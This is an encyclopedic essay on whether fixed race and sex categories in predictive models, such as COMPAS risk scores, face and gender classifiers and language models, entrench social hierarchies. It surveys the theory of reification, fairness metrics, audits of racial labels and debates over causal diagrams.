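# Reification in algorithmic systems: whether fixed categories in predictive models entrench the hierarchies they describe

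## What reification means and how categories enter a predictive model

Reification means treating something people made as if it were a natural, fixed thing. The word comes from the Latin *res* (thing) and *facere* (to make) and entered English in the 1860s. Social theorists have applied it to money, markets and the state. More recently, computer scientists, sociologists and lawyers have applied it to predictive models, which are programs that learn from past records to estimate something unknown about a new person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether police will arrest a defendant again.

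Many of the records used in predictive modeling sort people by race, sex or nationality. Some developers feed the category into the model. Others leave it out, and an auditor adds it later to check whether the model works the same way for each group. Critics object that in both cases people treat a product of history and power as a fact like blood type, and so help keep one group ranked above another. Defenders of the categories reply that nobody can find a gap between groups without recording who belongs to which. The two sides often mean different things by reification and have different parts of the model in mind.

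### The word and its two senses

The idea goes back to Marx, who observed in *Capital* that buyers and sellers take the price of a good for a property of the good, like its weight, when it comes from the way people organise work and exchange. Lukács (1923), in *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*, extended this to capitalist society as a whole. The basis of reification, he wrote, is that "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing". He described a subjective side, in which workers come to experience their own labour as a commodity separate from themselves, and an objective side, in which markets run on laws no individual can alter, so that even a worker who recognises the illusion still has to sell his labour at the going wage.

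In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), the sociologists Berger and Luckmann treat reification mainly as a matter of belief. People take the products of human activity for something else, such as facts of nature or the will of God, and can do so only by forgetting that they made them. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought the word into arguments about statistics with *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Psychologists had noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They used factor analysis to summarise that pattern as a single number, *g*, and some went on to describe *g* as a quantity of intelligence located in the brain. Gould accepted the arithmetic but objected to treating a summary of test scores as a thing inside the head. A data column headed "race" raises much the same concern.

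Vandenberghe's *Reification*, a history of the concept, sorts uses of the term by who does the reifying. Sometimes an analyst mistakes an abstraction for a thing, which is an error in the analyst's concepts. Sometimes institutions escape the control of the people who made them and constrain those people like natural forces, which makes reification a social process. Arguments about predictive models divide in the same way. One claim is that a model or its makers misdescribe a social category as a natural one (reification as mistake), and another is that using the category makes the division more real (reification as effect).

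Categories in a predictive model can affect what people believe about a group or the life chances of its members. A judge who reads hundreds of risk reports in which Black defendants score higher may come to think of criminality as a trait of the group. A high score can also keep a defendant in jail until trial, and the defendant may lose a job in that time, whatever the judge thinks about race.

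The mistake of treating race as natural and the harm done by using racial categories can occur separately. A medical statistician may know that racial categories are historical products and still write a formula that sends fewer Black patients to a specialist. Someone who publishes a theory of natural races in a journal nobody reads makes the mistake but has almost no effect. Even a complete proof that race is socially made therefore does not establish that a data column recording it harms anyone, and evidence of harm does not establish that anyone held a false theory of race.

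It is also easy to accuse someone of this mistake. Vandenberghe concedes that the accusation is "almost inevitable" in sociology, because one scholar's useful simplification is another's reified concept. A database column for marital status does not show that its designers take marriage for a fact of nature. A critic therefore needs evidence beyond the column itself, such as a modeller who explains a gap by group membership and looks no further, or one who uses one country's racial categories abroad as if they applied everywhere.

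### Natural kinds, social kinds and looping

Calling reification a mistake assumes a distinction between groupings that exist in nature and groupings that people make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind corresponds to a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. The chemical elements are the standard example. Every chlorine atom has seventeen protons, every argon atom has eighteen, and no atom falls in between. A chemist who learns how one sample of chlorine reacts can predict how the next will. The members of a natural kind need not occur in nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* allows for synthetic elements, because only the grouping has to be natural. The shoes in the category "footwear under $100" are real, but only shoppers' interests make them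 a group.

A social kind, such as widows or police officers, exists because of how people classify and treat one another. Without marriage, for example, there would be no widows. Social kinds are still real. The Stanford entry recounts the philosopher Ian Hacking's comparison of child abuse and satanic ritual abuse, two ideas that people constructed but of which only the first had any instances. Paediatricians in Denver put together the category of child abuse in 1961, and people who then looked for abused children found them. British investigators looked into reports of satanic ritual abuse in the 1990s and could not substantiate any of the charges.

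Some philosophers doubt that a category must be independent of human thought to count as natural. Ereshefsky, in *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence and Defeasibility* (2019), calls this requirement problematic because many successful scientific classifications depend on what people think and do. This matters for race because a category with no basis in nature can still predict well. If landlords, schools and police treat Black and white residents differently for generations, a model that takes race as an input may forecast income or arrest better than one that does not, because of that treatment. Brewer (2025) builds a theory on this point in *Regulatory Kinds*, arguing that racial labels behave like natural kinds because hospitals, courts and statistical offices keep reusing them, and each use makes the next look better founded. If he is right, predictive success is no evidence that a category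 is natural.

Hacking is best known for the looping effect, in which people change in response to a classification and the classification then has to change to fit them. His lecture *Kinds of People* (2007) uses the Persian empire only as an illustration. Officials sorted conquered peoples for tax and recruitment, and sculptors at Persepolis carved each people bringing its typical tribute. Craftsmen in each province then tried to bring finer goods every year, which changed what was typical of them. Five things interact in the looping effect: the classification, the people in it, the institutions that apply it, the knowledge about those people, and the experts who hold that knowledge. Hacking set race aside as a topic because he thought it far older and more entrenched than any science of it.

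Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, accepts that labels change people but thinks Hacking concluded too much from this. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but psychiatrists would have to revise what they mean by depression only if many patients changed in the same direction, far enough that the old criteria no longer fitted. Whether this happens has to be settled by evidence in each case. Looping also requires that people know about the label. Brewer points out that a racial category can influence a risk score or decisions in an emergency room without the person's knowledge, so a model can affect life chances without looping.

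### A predictive model in notation

Developers start with records of people whose outcomes are already known, with one row per person. X is the set of features, the columns a model may use, such as age or number of earlier arrests. A is the group attribute, the column that records race, sex or another protected category. Y is the outcome the developers care about, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the model's prediction of it. In training, the developers use an algorithm to find a rule that computes Ŷ from X and matches the known Y as often as possible. They then apply the rule to people whose outcomes are not yet known.

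A category can enter this scheme in four places. The most visible is the input, where developers include A among the features. A model that takes race as an input is called race-aware, and one that does not is called race-blind. Some medical formulas are race-aware because they contain a race correction, a term that changes a patient's result according to recorded race.

Leaving A out does not remove the information, because other columns, called proxies, carry it. Zip code, income and arrest history are common examples, but *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that online purchases or location data may track race more closely, and that neither programmers nor courts have an agreed definition of a proxy. A deeper difficulty is that a programmer who removes proxies to isolate race itself is removing the sort of facts from which officials have assigned race. The article illustrates this with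 Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who applied for United States citizenship when the law limited naturalisation to white people and people of African descent. A federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born at Amritsar, counted as white. Judges decided his race from his caste, ancestry and birthplace.

The third way categories enter a model is through the outcome column, Y, which often records an institution's actions rather than a person's. A model meant to predict crime usually learns from arrests, so if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who behave identically can have different values of Y. Even a model with no race column and no obvious proxy would then learn the pattern of policing.

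Lastly, an auditor can use A to grade a finished model. The category plays no part in the predictions, but it decides whose error rates the auditor compares. Auditors mostly use measures such as these, here for two groups written A=0 and A=1:

- Demographic parity: the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group, P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1).
- Equal opportunity: among people whose outcome is in fact positive, the model catches the same share of each group, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1).
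- Calibration: among people with the same score s, the same share of each group has the outcome, P(Y=1 | S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=1).

All three formulas contain A, and the last two also contain Y. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, complain that researchers have closely studied the relations between such formulas but paid little attention to how the labels in A were assigned.

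### The race labels in the COMPAS audit

The best-known audit of this kind concerns COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. The scores run from 1 to 10 and are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, but the news organisation ProPublica reported that they include "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?" The answer can act as a proxy for race because the United States imprisons Black people at higher rates.

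For its audit, published with the methods note *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. The counts it published give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
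|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score (demographic parity) | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with a new arrest (equal opportunity) | 72% | 52% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score (a coarse check of calibration) | 63% | 59% |

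A race-blind score thus missed demographic parity and equal opportunity by wide margins and came fairly close on the last row. ProPublica stressed the false positives. Northpointe reanalysed the data and defended its product. The quarrel has an arithmetical root. Write p for the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV for the rate in the table's last row, and TPR for the rate in the equal opportunity row. Then

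false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For Black defendants this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. Even if Northpointe had made the last two factors equal across the groups, the group with more arrests would still have had more false positives. So the dispute depends heavily on p, which is a count of arrests. ProPublica's review of earlier research quotes Canadian authors who suspected that bias in the justice system "may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism".

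The comparison above depends just as heavily on who counts as Black or white. ProPublica took the race labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which sorted people as black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American and marked 343 cases "Other". The comparison leaves out the 1,064 people under labels other than black and white. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the county had decided each person's race, and he did not know. They found no explanation for the list of categories either, though they suspect that a 1977 federal directive influenced it. The list resembles the one in the census, but it treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and has no entry for Pacific Islanders. Hanna and colleagues report that in other jurisdictions, the race in police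 records may come from what the person said, other state records or what an officer saw, and that one person's race can change between records in the same jurisdiction.

A dark-skinned woman whose parents came to Florida from the Dominican Republic may call herself both Black and Latina. On a census form with separate questions for ethnicity and race, she can mark Hispanic on one and Black on the other. The sheriff's list has room for one answer. One officer may enter "black" based on her appearance, and another may enter "Hispanic" a year later based on her surname. A face classifier, a program that assigns a label from a photograph, would choose from its developers' list using only the image, not her ancestry or her own account of herself. In *Gender Shades*, their test of commercial face-analysis software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru graded faces by skin tone because they thought race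 labels were too unstable.

Records often disagree about a person's race or ethnicity. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) linked justice records to census data, where most entries come from the person or a relative. They estimated that race or ethnicity was mismeasured for 17 percent of defendants and 10 percent of prison inmates. "Mismeasured" here means at odds with the census data, so the first figure can also be read as two government records disagreeing about roughly one defendant in six, without assuming that race has a single correct value. Evidence for Action summarises similar research in hospitals, in which a team linked health records to census data and found substantial disagreement about the same patients. The team reached different conclusions about health disparities depending on which record it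 used.

How much this affects the COMPAS result depends on the pattern of the disagreements. If clerks had swapped the labels of one in ten Black and one in ten white defendants at random, the measured gap in false positive rates would have shrunk from 21 points to about 17, because each group would contain some members of the other. Random errors in the sheriff's labels would therefore mean that ProPublica understated the gap. But if officers judged race partly by the neighbourhood, the charge or the person's record, the labels would already contain some of the information COMPAS uses to predict, and ProPublica could have overstated the gap. We can't tell which happened without knowing how Broward's officers chose the labels.

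## The case that fixed categories present a social ranking as natural

Critics of racial categories would object to a race column even if Broward County's officers had recorded every defendant's race exactly as the defendant would have stated it. They argue that "Black" and "white" name positions in a ranking that Americans built and have kept up, and that a data column presents those positions as facts about individuals, like a date of birth. Benthall and Haynes complain that computer scientists treat race and sex as nominal categories, meaning labels with no order among them, such as car colours. They see each as a system of unequal statuses.

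### The racial formation cycle

Benthall and Haynes take the term racial formation from the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who use it for the political contest through which racial categories change. Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle that begins when people ascribe a race to someone based on looks, ancestry and signs of class. Landlords, schools and employers then sort people by that label into different places and social circles. Those places offer unequal opportunities, so the groups end up with unequal incomes, health and arrest records. Observers take this inequality as evidence for the racial categories and apply them to the next person.

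A mortgage lender can help make a social ranking look natural without holding any theory of race. It trains a model on old loan records, and the model gives low scores to applicants from a poor neighbourhood where most residents are Black. Fewer of them buy homes, and the neighbourhood stays poor. An analyst later tabulates repayment by race, finds a gap, and concludes that race predicts default. On Benthall and Haynes's account, the gap reflects how people have been sorted. They write that race is a way of dividing up life chances, so racial statistics are "by necessity correlated with social outcomes".

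They assembled the cycle from a survey of sociology and admit it is an over-simplification. The research they cite supports some links better than others. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues compared Black and white children who grew up on the same city block, went to the same school and had parents with similar incomes and wealth. The Black children still had less upward mobility, and the gap came entirely from the boys. Unequal outcomes are therefore well documented, but separation by neighbourhood can't explain all of them. The evidence for the return step, from outcomes back to the category, is weaker. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner reported that people's recorded race sometimes changed after they had been in prison or on welfare, but other researchers attributed those changes to measurement error.

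Benthall and Haynes derive a dilemma from this cycle for anyone designing a system that allocates resources. A race-blind model learns from the records of an unequal society and passes the inequality on. A race-aware model and an auditor who compares groups both have to put people into racial categories again. Since the categories rank people by definition, Benthall and Haynes hold that using them reifies race even when the purpose is to reduce racism. Others could also use the labels for worse purposes.

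Facebook had an advertising feature called "ethnic affinity" that let advertisers in the United States target African American, Hispanic or Asian American users. The company had never asked users their race, but inferred an affinity from the pages and posts they engaged with. ProPublica discovered that advertisers could use the feature to keep those groups from seeing housing adverts, which is illegal, and Facebook withdrew it. Other researchers then showed that advertisers could still discriminate on the platform without it. Making a model blind to race is also difficult. To remove proxies for race, a developer must first decide which variables have a racial character, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes this as a power that only judges used to hold.

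The two sides of the dilemma are not evenly balanced, because "reify" refers to a different harm on each. Benthall and Haynes can point to a mechanism by which a race-blind lending model affects life chances. Their case against using racial categories deliberately is mostly that the categories are unequal in meaning, so using them affirms the inequality. They don't estimate how much an audit such as ProPublica's strengthens belief in race, and without an estimate a designer can't weigh that harm against the benefit of revealing disparities. They propose having an algorithm find segregated groups without using racial labels, but they had not built or tested this, and Hanna and colleagues think replacing race with such groups would be a grave error. A more modest suggestion is to record who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances.

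### Race as an attribute and race as a relation

Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness researchers treat race as an attribute of individuals when it is closer to a relation, located in institutions and social structures. A person's height is an attribute that a doctor can measure by examining that person alone, whereas being a tenant depends on a landlord and on laws that set out what each owes the other. A data column with one value per person can record race only as an attribute.

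The equation for demographic parity stays the same if an auditor swaps the group labels 0 and 1, so a bank that rejects too many Black applicants violates it in the same way as a bank that rejects too many white applicants. Hanna and colleagues object that such criteria leave out the hierarchy between the groups and treat all disadvantaged groups as interchangeable. A regulator who wants everyone treated by the same rule may welcome this symmetry, but someone trying to undo segregation needs to know which group the law kept out of which neighbourhoods, and the formula doesn't include that information.

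Researchers who think of race as an attribute may also look for causes in the wrong place. If they attribute a gap in disease to race itself, they may overlook housing, work and medical treatment, and officials may then fund the wrong remedy. Hanna and colleagues point to epidemiologists who have moved from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism. They find a similar move in research on policing. Rashida Richardson and colleagues examined 13 American jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, police had fed the software data from periods when the department was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The team established this from police conduct, without comparing the software's results by race.

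Hanna and colleagues also give a short history of how statisticians and officials developed racial counting, partly to rank people. Francis Galton, a eugenicist who did much to found social statistics, used the new methods to argue that Europeans were superior. The US Constitution tied the census to slavery from the start by counting an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one when apportioning seats in Congress. Late in the nineteenth century, census officials added "quadroon" and "octoroon" for people with supposed fractions of Black ancestry. By 1930, Benthall and Haynes write, they had dropped the mixed categories and counted anyone with any African ancestry as "Negro". According to KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data*, census-takers decided a person's race by observation until the middle of the twentieth century, using criteria that ranged from physical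 features to social norms. In 1960 the Census Bureau began asking people to state their own race. A 1977 federal directive set out five groups for government agencies, and companies and schools copied them.

Officials drew up the census's racial categories to rank people, but civil rights agencies later used the same categories to detect discrimination, so a category's origin does not settle what it does now. The history is better evidence that treating the categories as natural is a mistake, because the census list changed with ideological disputes, court cases and lobbying while the people it described had much the same ancestors from one census to the next.

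### Categories in fairness research and face datasets

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined how racial categories were used in 60 papers that dealt with fairness and mentioned race. All came from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in algorithms. Of these, 24 mentioned race without sorting anyone by it, and 12 left the groups abstract so that a user could put in any groups. The other 24 named specific categories, using 14 different lists between them. The most common list, used in 11 papers, had only Black and white or close equivalents. None used the exact list from the census.

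Only nine of those 24 papers gave any reason for the list. Some authors said the data came that way, and others said their algorithm could handle only two groups. One team had no data on sensitive characteristics, so it used "the first binary feature" in the dataset as a substitute. This is a clear example of the interchangeable groups that Hanna and colleagues criticize, since the mathematics worked equally well on a column that recorded something else.

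Abdu and colleagues also found that only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they handled people of mixed race. One classified them as "mixed", one as "other", and one excluded them. This choice can change a result substantially. For example, a lender might approve 40 of 100 Black applicants, 60 of 100 applicants who are both Black and white, and 140 of 200 white applicants. An auditor who counts the mixed group as Black would report a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white approval rates, while one who excludes them would report 30. Such choices can also be made for political gain. Abdu (2023), in a summary of the study, mentions a recent effort by Louisiana to weaken Black voters by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

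The survey mostly suggests, though, that researchers do not take race for a fact of nature. Of the papers, 45 percent described race as a legally protected category, 10 percent referred to observable physical differences, and about 3 percent referred to ethnic origin. Researchers who believed in natural races would also be unlikely to use 14 different lists of them. These findings suggest indifference more than a belief in biological race. The survey covers only the first three years of one conference, and one person did the coding, but the indifference seems to have lasted. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found little attention to why researchers choose the categories they do.

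Computer vision offers a harder test because the labels come from someone looking at a photograph. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) used four collections of face images that researchers use to check software for bias. All four sort faces as Black, white, East Asian or South Asian, under slightly varying names. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each collection, so that each learned how that collection's annotators assigned race, and then ran all four on the same faces.

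A classifier trained on a collection of faces called BFW matched the labels on 90 percent of BFW's own faces but only 64 percent of those in another collection, FairFace. BFW contains only 800 people, so the classifier may have done worse on FairFace because the faces were unfamiliar. Khan and Fu therefore split each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers from the same collection mostly agreed with one another more than classifiers from different collections did, though each was trained on only a third of its collection. Agreement was between 3 and 9 percent higher, so the collections do seem to follow different rules, but the difference is modest.

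Next they gathered a few dozen photographs from each of eight ethnic groups, with two groups for each racial category. They measured agreement among the classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the classifiers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
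| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

Khan and Fu conclude that the collections encode stereotypes. Across the four collections, the classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black, and the low figure for Ethiopians suggests that this is because annotators had a narrow idea of who looks Black. The level of agreement alone proves little, because Khan and Fu write in their introduction that either result would be troubling. If the collections disagreed about race, progress against bias measured on one would be unlikely to carry over to another, while extreme agreement might be a sign of stereotyping. The gap between Gambians and Ethiopians, two of the eight groups, is more informative, since annotators with a broad idea of the category should have produced similar figures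 for both. The sample is still small, with 27 to 49 photographs per group.

People who label faces today know about the problem. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a vast collection of captioned web images, states that an "objectively valid" set of racial categories is impossible. It still labels the images, but allows "unclear" as an answer. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) describes every such scheme as open to criticism but necessary for evaluation, and lists three of Khan and Fu's four collections among the representative training sets.

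Much of this scheme is American. Khan and Fu trace its categories partly to the US census and point out that it has no clear place for people from the Middle East or North Africa, or for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to exporting it, above all to Europe, where racial categories are not in common use. They want developers to drop the race variable and record whatever people discriminate by in a given place. Their lay summary suggests skin tone, spoken language and nationality, which developers would choose together with the communities affected. They have not tested this proposal in an experiment. European officials use a similar premise to defend not counting people by race, according to a commentary published by the Race Equality Foundation (2026), a British charity. Among other reasons, they say that race is a construct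 which official categories would legitimise. The commentator regards this as a justification found after the fact.

### Gender classifiers

With sex, the criticism has to be narrower, because bodies do differ by sex in ways that matter to medicine. Critics object to software that infers gender, a social and personal category, from the shape of a face. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on the technique from leading pattern recognition journals and conferences. Keyes checked whether they treated gender as binary (everyone is either a man or a woman), immutable (nobody can change category) and physiological (an observer can read gender off the body). Transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, contradict all three assumptions. According to Vice, researchers treated gender as binary more than 90 percent of the time and as immutable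 more than 70 percent of the time. Of the papers specifically about gender recognition, more than 80 percent treated gender as purely physiological.

This is stronger evidence of reification as mistake than anything Abdu and colleagues found for race. The fairness researchers mostly called race a legal or social category, while the gender researchers built the assumption that gender is natural into the task. Keyes also looked at 12 papers that used such software to study social media and other behaviour, and found that they made the same assumption and did not discuss its problems.

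*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial gender classification services on 2,450 Instagram portraits whose owners had labelled their own gender, 350 for each of seven labels. According to figures released by the University of Colorado Boulder, the services were right on average about 98.3 percent of cisgender women and 97.6 percent of cisgender men. They misclassified trans men as women up to 38 percent of the time. They misclassified every person who was neither a man nor a woman, because they could output only "male" or "female". Better training photographs might reduce the errors on trans men, but they could not correct the others without a change to the list of outputs.

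Users may never see the list of categories the software uses. Scheuerman and colleagues report that after Facebook let people enter a wider range of genders in their profiles, it still sorted them into two for advertisers. Medical researchers also blur sex and gender. A review of more than two dozen papers on medical machine learning found that nearly all used a binary sex variable, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Some called it "gender" even though the values were M and F. A hospital model trained on such data has no information about whether a transgender patient's entry describes hormones, anatomy or how the patient lives.

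Keyes also warned about how misclassification could affect people. Researchers had proposed using gender recognition to control entry to toilets and changing rooms, with an alarm for anyone of the "wrong" gender. A person the software misclassified would then be confronted by a guard as well as recorded incorrectly in a database. This warning was a forecast, because many commercial applications were little more than prototypes when Keyes wrote, although the technique was already in early use for demographic analysis and shopping recommendations.

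### Language models

A large language model learns from text, so its training data has no column for race that a developer could delete to make the model race-blind. The model learns racial categories from writers who described people as Black, Asian or Hispanic, or didn't mention race. These writers have already carried out ascription, the first step in Benthall and Haynes's cycle, thousands of times. The developer can't identify them, and so can't follow Benthall and Haynes's advice to record who assigned each label and when.

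Critics of these models worry less about wrong scores than about flattening, in which a model portrays the members of a group as more alike than they are. This can happen even if no one builds in the assumption that a job belongs to one group. If 60 percent of the workers in an occupation are white women and a model always returns the most likely description, every worker it generates will be a white woman.

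*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares the race and gender of workers invented by several language models, across 41 occupations, with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau lets a worker be both Hispanic and white, Black or Asian, so its percentages can add up to more than 100. If an occupation is 80 percent white, 12 percent Black, 6 percent Asian and 20 percent Hispanic, the total is 118, and the researchers took the extra 18 percent as the share of workers with overlapping labels. The models failed to reproduce this overlap and tended to treat "Hispanic" as an alternative to a race. The sheriff's list in Broward County did the same, but an official drew up that list, while the language models produced exclusive categories without one.

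The result is limited evidence that language models make the same mistake. The Bureau's tables don't report other combinations, such as Black and white, so the audit can't show how the models handle those. The workers are also fictional, so the audit doesn't show that anyone lost a job. To show an effect on real people, researchers would have to find readers who changed their view of Hispanic people after reading about such characters, or employers who used the characters to make decisions.

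### Prediction without a belief in natural races

Defenders of including a race column can accept nearly all of this history and still deny that the column presents a social ranking as natural. Postal officials drew postcode boundaries to make delivering letters easier, yet postcodes predict income, and a lender can use them without supposing that the boundaries are natural. Race can predict in the same way, because a training algorithm finds columns that vary with the outcome, whatever the reason. A modeller can therefore use race as a predictor while fully agreeing with Benthall and Haynes.

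The objection shows that many of the people critics accuse of this mistake haven't made it. Researchers who call race a protected legal category, or who say that no valid list of races exists, haven't mistaken it for a natural category like a chemical element. Benthall and Haynes can accept this, since on their account the harm doesn't depend on anyone's theory of race. A lender who knows exactly why Black applicants have lower incomes, and lends them less for that reason, perpetuates the inequality as surely as one who believes in inferior races. But a critic who takes this position has replaced an argument about what race is with a claim about cause and effect, and needs evidence of the effects.

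Another reply is that the postcode comparison fails because readers interpret postcodes and race differently. Few people who learn that a postcode has a high default rate conclude that its residents are by nature bad at paying debts, but many, including Galton, have drawn that sort of conclusion about race. Hanna and colleagues have this worry about health research, where a statistician who knows better publishes a difference by race and doctors take it for a difference in bodies. On this view, a modeller can avoid the mistake and still pass it on, because the race column comes with no explanation of the difference. This is plausible, but only experiments on readers can confirm it.

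Critics can also question how well the categories predict. A social category is informative only where people keep treating its members in the way that made it informative, and a developer who uses it in a different country or for a different task cannot be sure that they do. In *Epistemological Pitfalls in the Proxy Theory of Race*, Malinowska and Serpico (2023) raise this objection in genomics, where American federal guidelines lead researchers to use ethnic and racial identity as a proxy for genetic make-up. They argue that the categories are too imprecise and that researchers should no longer have to use them. The objection is much weaker against a bank predicting repayment in a segregated American city, because the bank is making predictions about the same people whose treatment made the category informative.

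The critics disagree on what a corrected column would record. Hanna and colleagues insist that race exists as a social thing with real power. Kaplan (2024), in *Race and Racialized Populations*, holds that there are no races, only racialized populations, which are groups that other people have treated as races. A sheriff's clerk who followed Kaplan would replace "race: Black" with something like "treated as Black by this office". Every row would keep its value, so a model trained on the data would make the same predictions. But a judge who read the new heading might be quicker to ask what the office had done.

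## The argument that race and sex are not separable causes

People who suspect discrimination usually want to know whether race made a difference, such as whether a bank would have lent to the same applicant had she been white. Loan records alone aren't enough to tell, because Black and white applicants also differ in income, savings and much else. Researchers therefore often draw a causal diagram, in which arrows between variables show what they think affects what. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that a diagram with race or sex as a separate cause misdescribes what race and sex are. This is a charge of reification as mistake, and it applies even to researchers who say race is socially made, because the mistake lies in the assumptions of their method.

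### Berkeley admissions as a causal diagram

In a well-known case from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 percent of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for the number of applicants. Two invented departments, each of which treats men and women exactly alike, reproduce the overall figures:

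| | Admission rate | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department with many places | 60% | 600 | 360 | 375 | 225 |
| Department with few places | 20% | 400 | 80 | 625 | 125 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 350 (35%) |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, uses Berkeley as a textbook case. He draws one arrow from sex to department choice, another from department choice to admission, and a third straight from sex to admission. Write A for sex, D for department choice and Y for admission. The diagram then stands for two equations:

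D = f(A)

Y = g(A, D)

Pearl writes do(A=male) for setting a variable from outside, as opposed to picking out the applicants who happen to be men. The controlled direct effect of sex on admission to the maths department is

P(Y=1 | do(A=male), do(D=maths)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=female), do(D=maths)).

Measuring the direct effect is like sending every applicant to maths and then changing only the sex on their forms. In the invented figures, the direct effect is zero in both departments, and the whole nine-point gap arises through department choice. Pearl treats the direct effect as the measure of intentional discrimination, so by his standard, figures like these would mean that the admissions committees had not intentionally discriminated.

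### Modularity and constitutive features

The calculation depends on modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. A car's headlights and brakes are modular in this sense. At Berkeley, modularity implies that men and women could start choosing departments at equal rates without any change in what sex means or how it affects committees.

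In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny that sex is a separable cause of the features associated with it. In their view, being a woman in American society partly consists in being someone whom others expect to study literature and not maths. They call such a feature constitutive, meaning that it is part of what belonging to the group is and not an effect of belonging to it. A cause comes before its effect, but the two hydrogen atoms in a water molecule are part of what makes it water, not an earlier cause of it. Removing one leaves a hydroxide ion.

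The main analogy in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is with religion. Suppose a researcher draws a causal diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in papal infallibility, and wants to separate the effect of being Catholic on some outcome from the effects of that practice and belief. If the diagram were modular, every Catholic could switch to attending synagogue on Saturdays and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual can be Catholic and never go to Mass. But modularity fails when the practice changes for everyone, because Catholicism would then be a different religion.

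To show that sex works in the same way, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational, and perhaps unkind, but nobody would want a civil rights law about earlobes. That would change if people with attached earlobes were also steered away from maths and treated as suited to other work. They conclude that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong only because of the social pattern around sex, which Pearl's diagram represents as separate effects. A researcher who removes those effects to isolate sex also removes what made the treatment sex discrimination.

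The earlobe case does show that the pattern explains why discrimination by sex matters so much, but not that the pattern is part of what sex is. Regulators care about asbestos because it causes cancer, but cancer isn't part of what asbestos is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that asbestos would exist without the cancer, whereas a social status would not exist without the treatment that goes with it. That answer rests on a general theory of social categories, which they leave to other work to defend, and they give no method for deciding which features are constitutive. Data may not settle that question either. When women entered law and medicine in large numbers in the late twentieth century, the enrolment figures were consistent both with sex staying the same while one of its effects weakened and with a change in what it means to be a woman.

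They propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams that show which social facts make up a category. For sex, these facts might include that more men than women apply to maths and that people associate maths with men. The arrows would not represent order in time. A user would consider how the meaning of the category would change if one of the facts changed, and which facts an institution may fairly act on.

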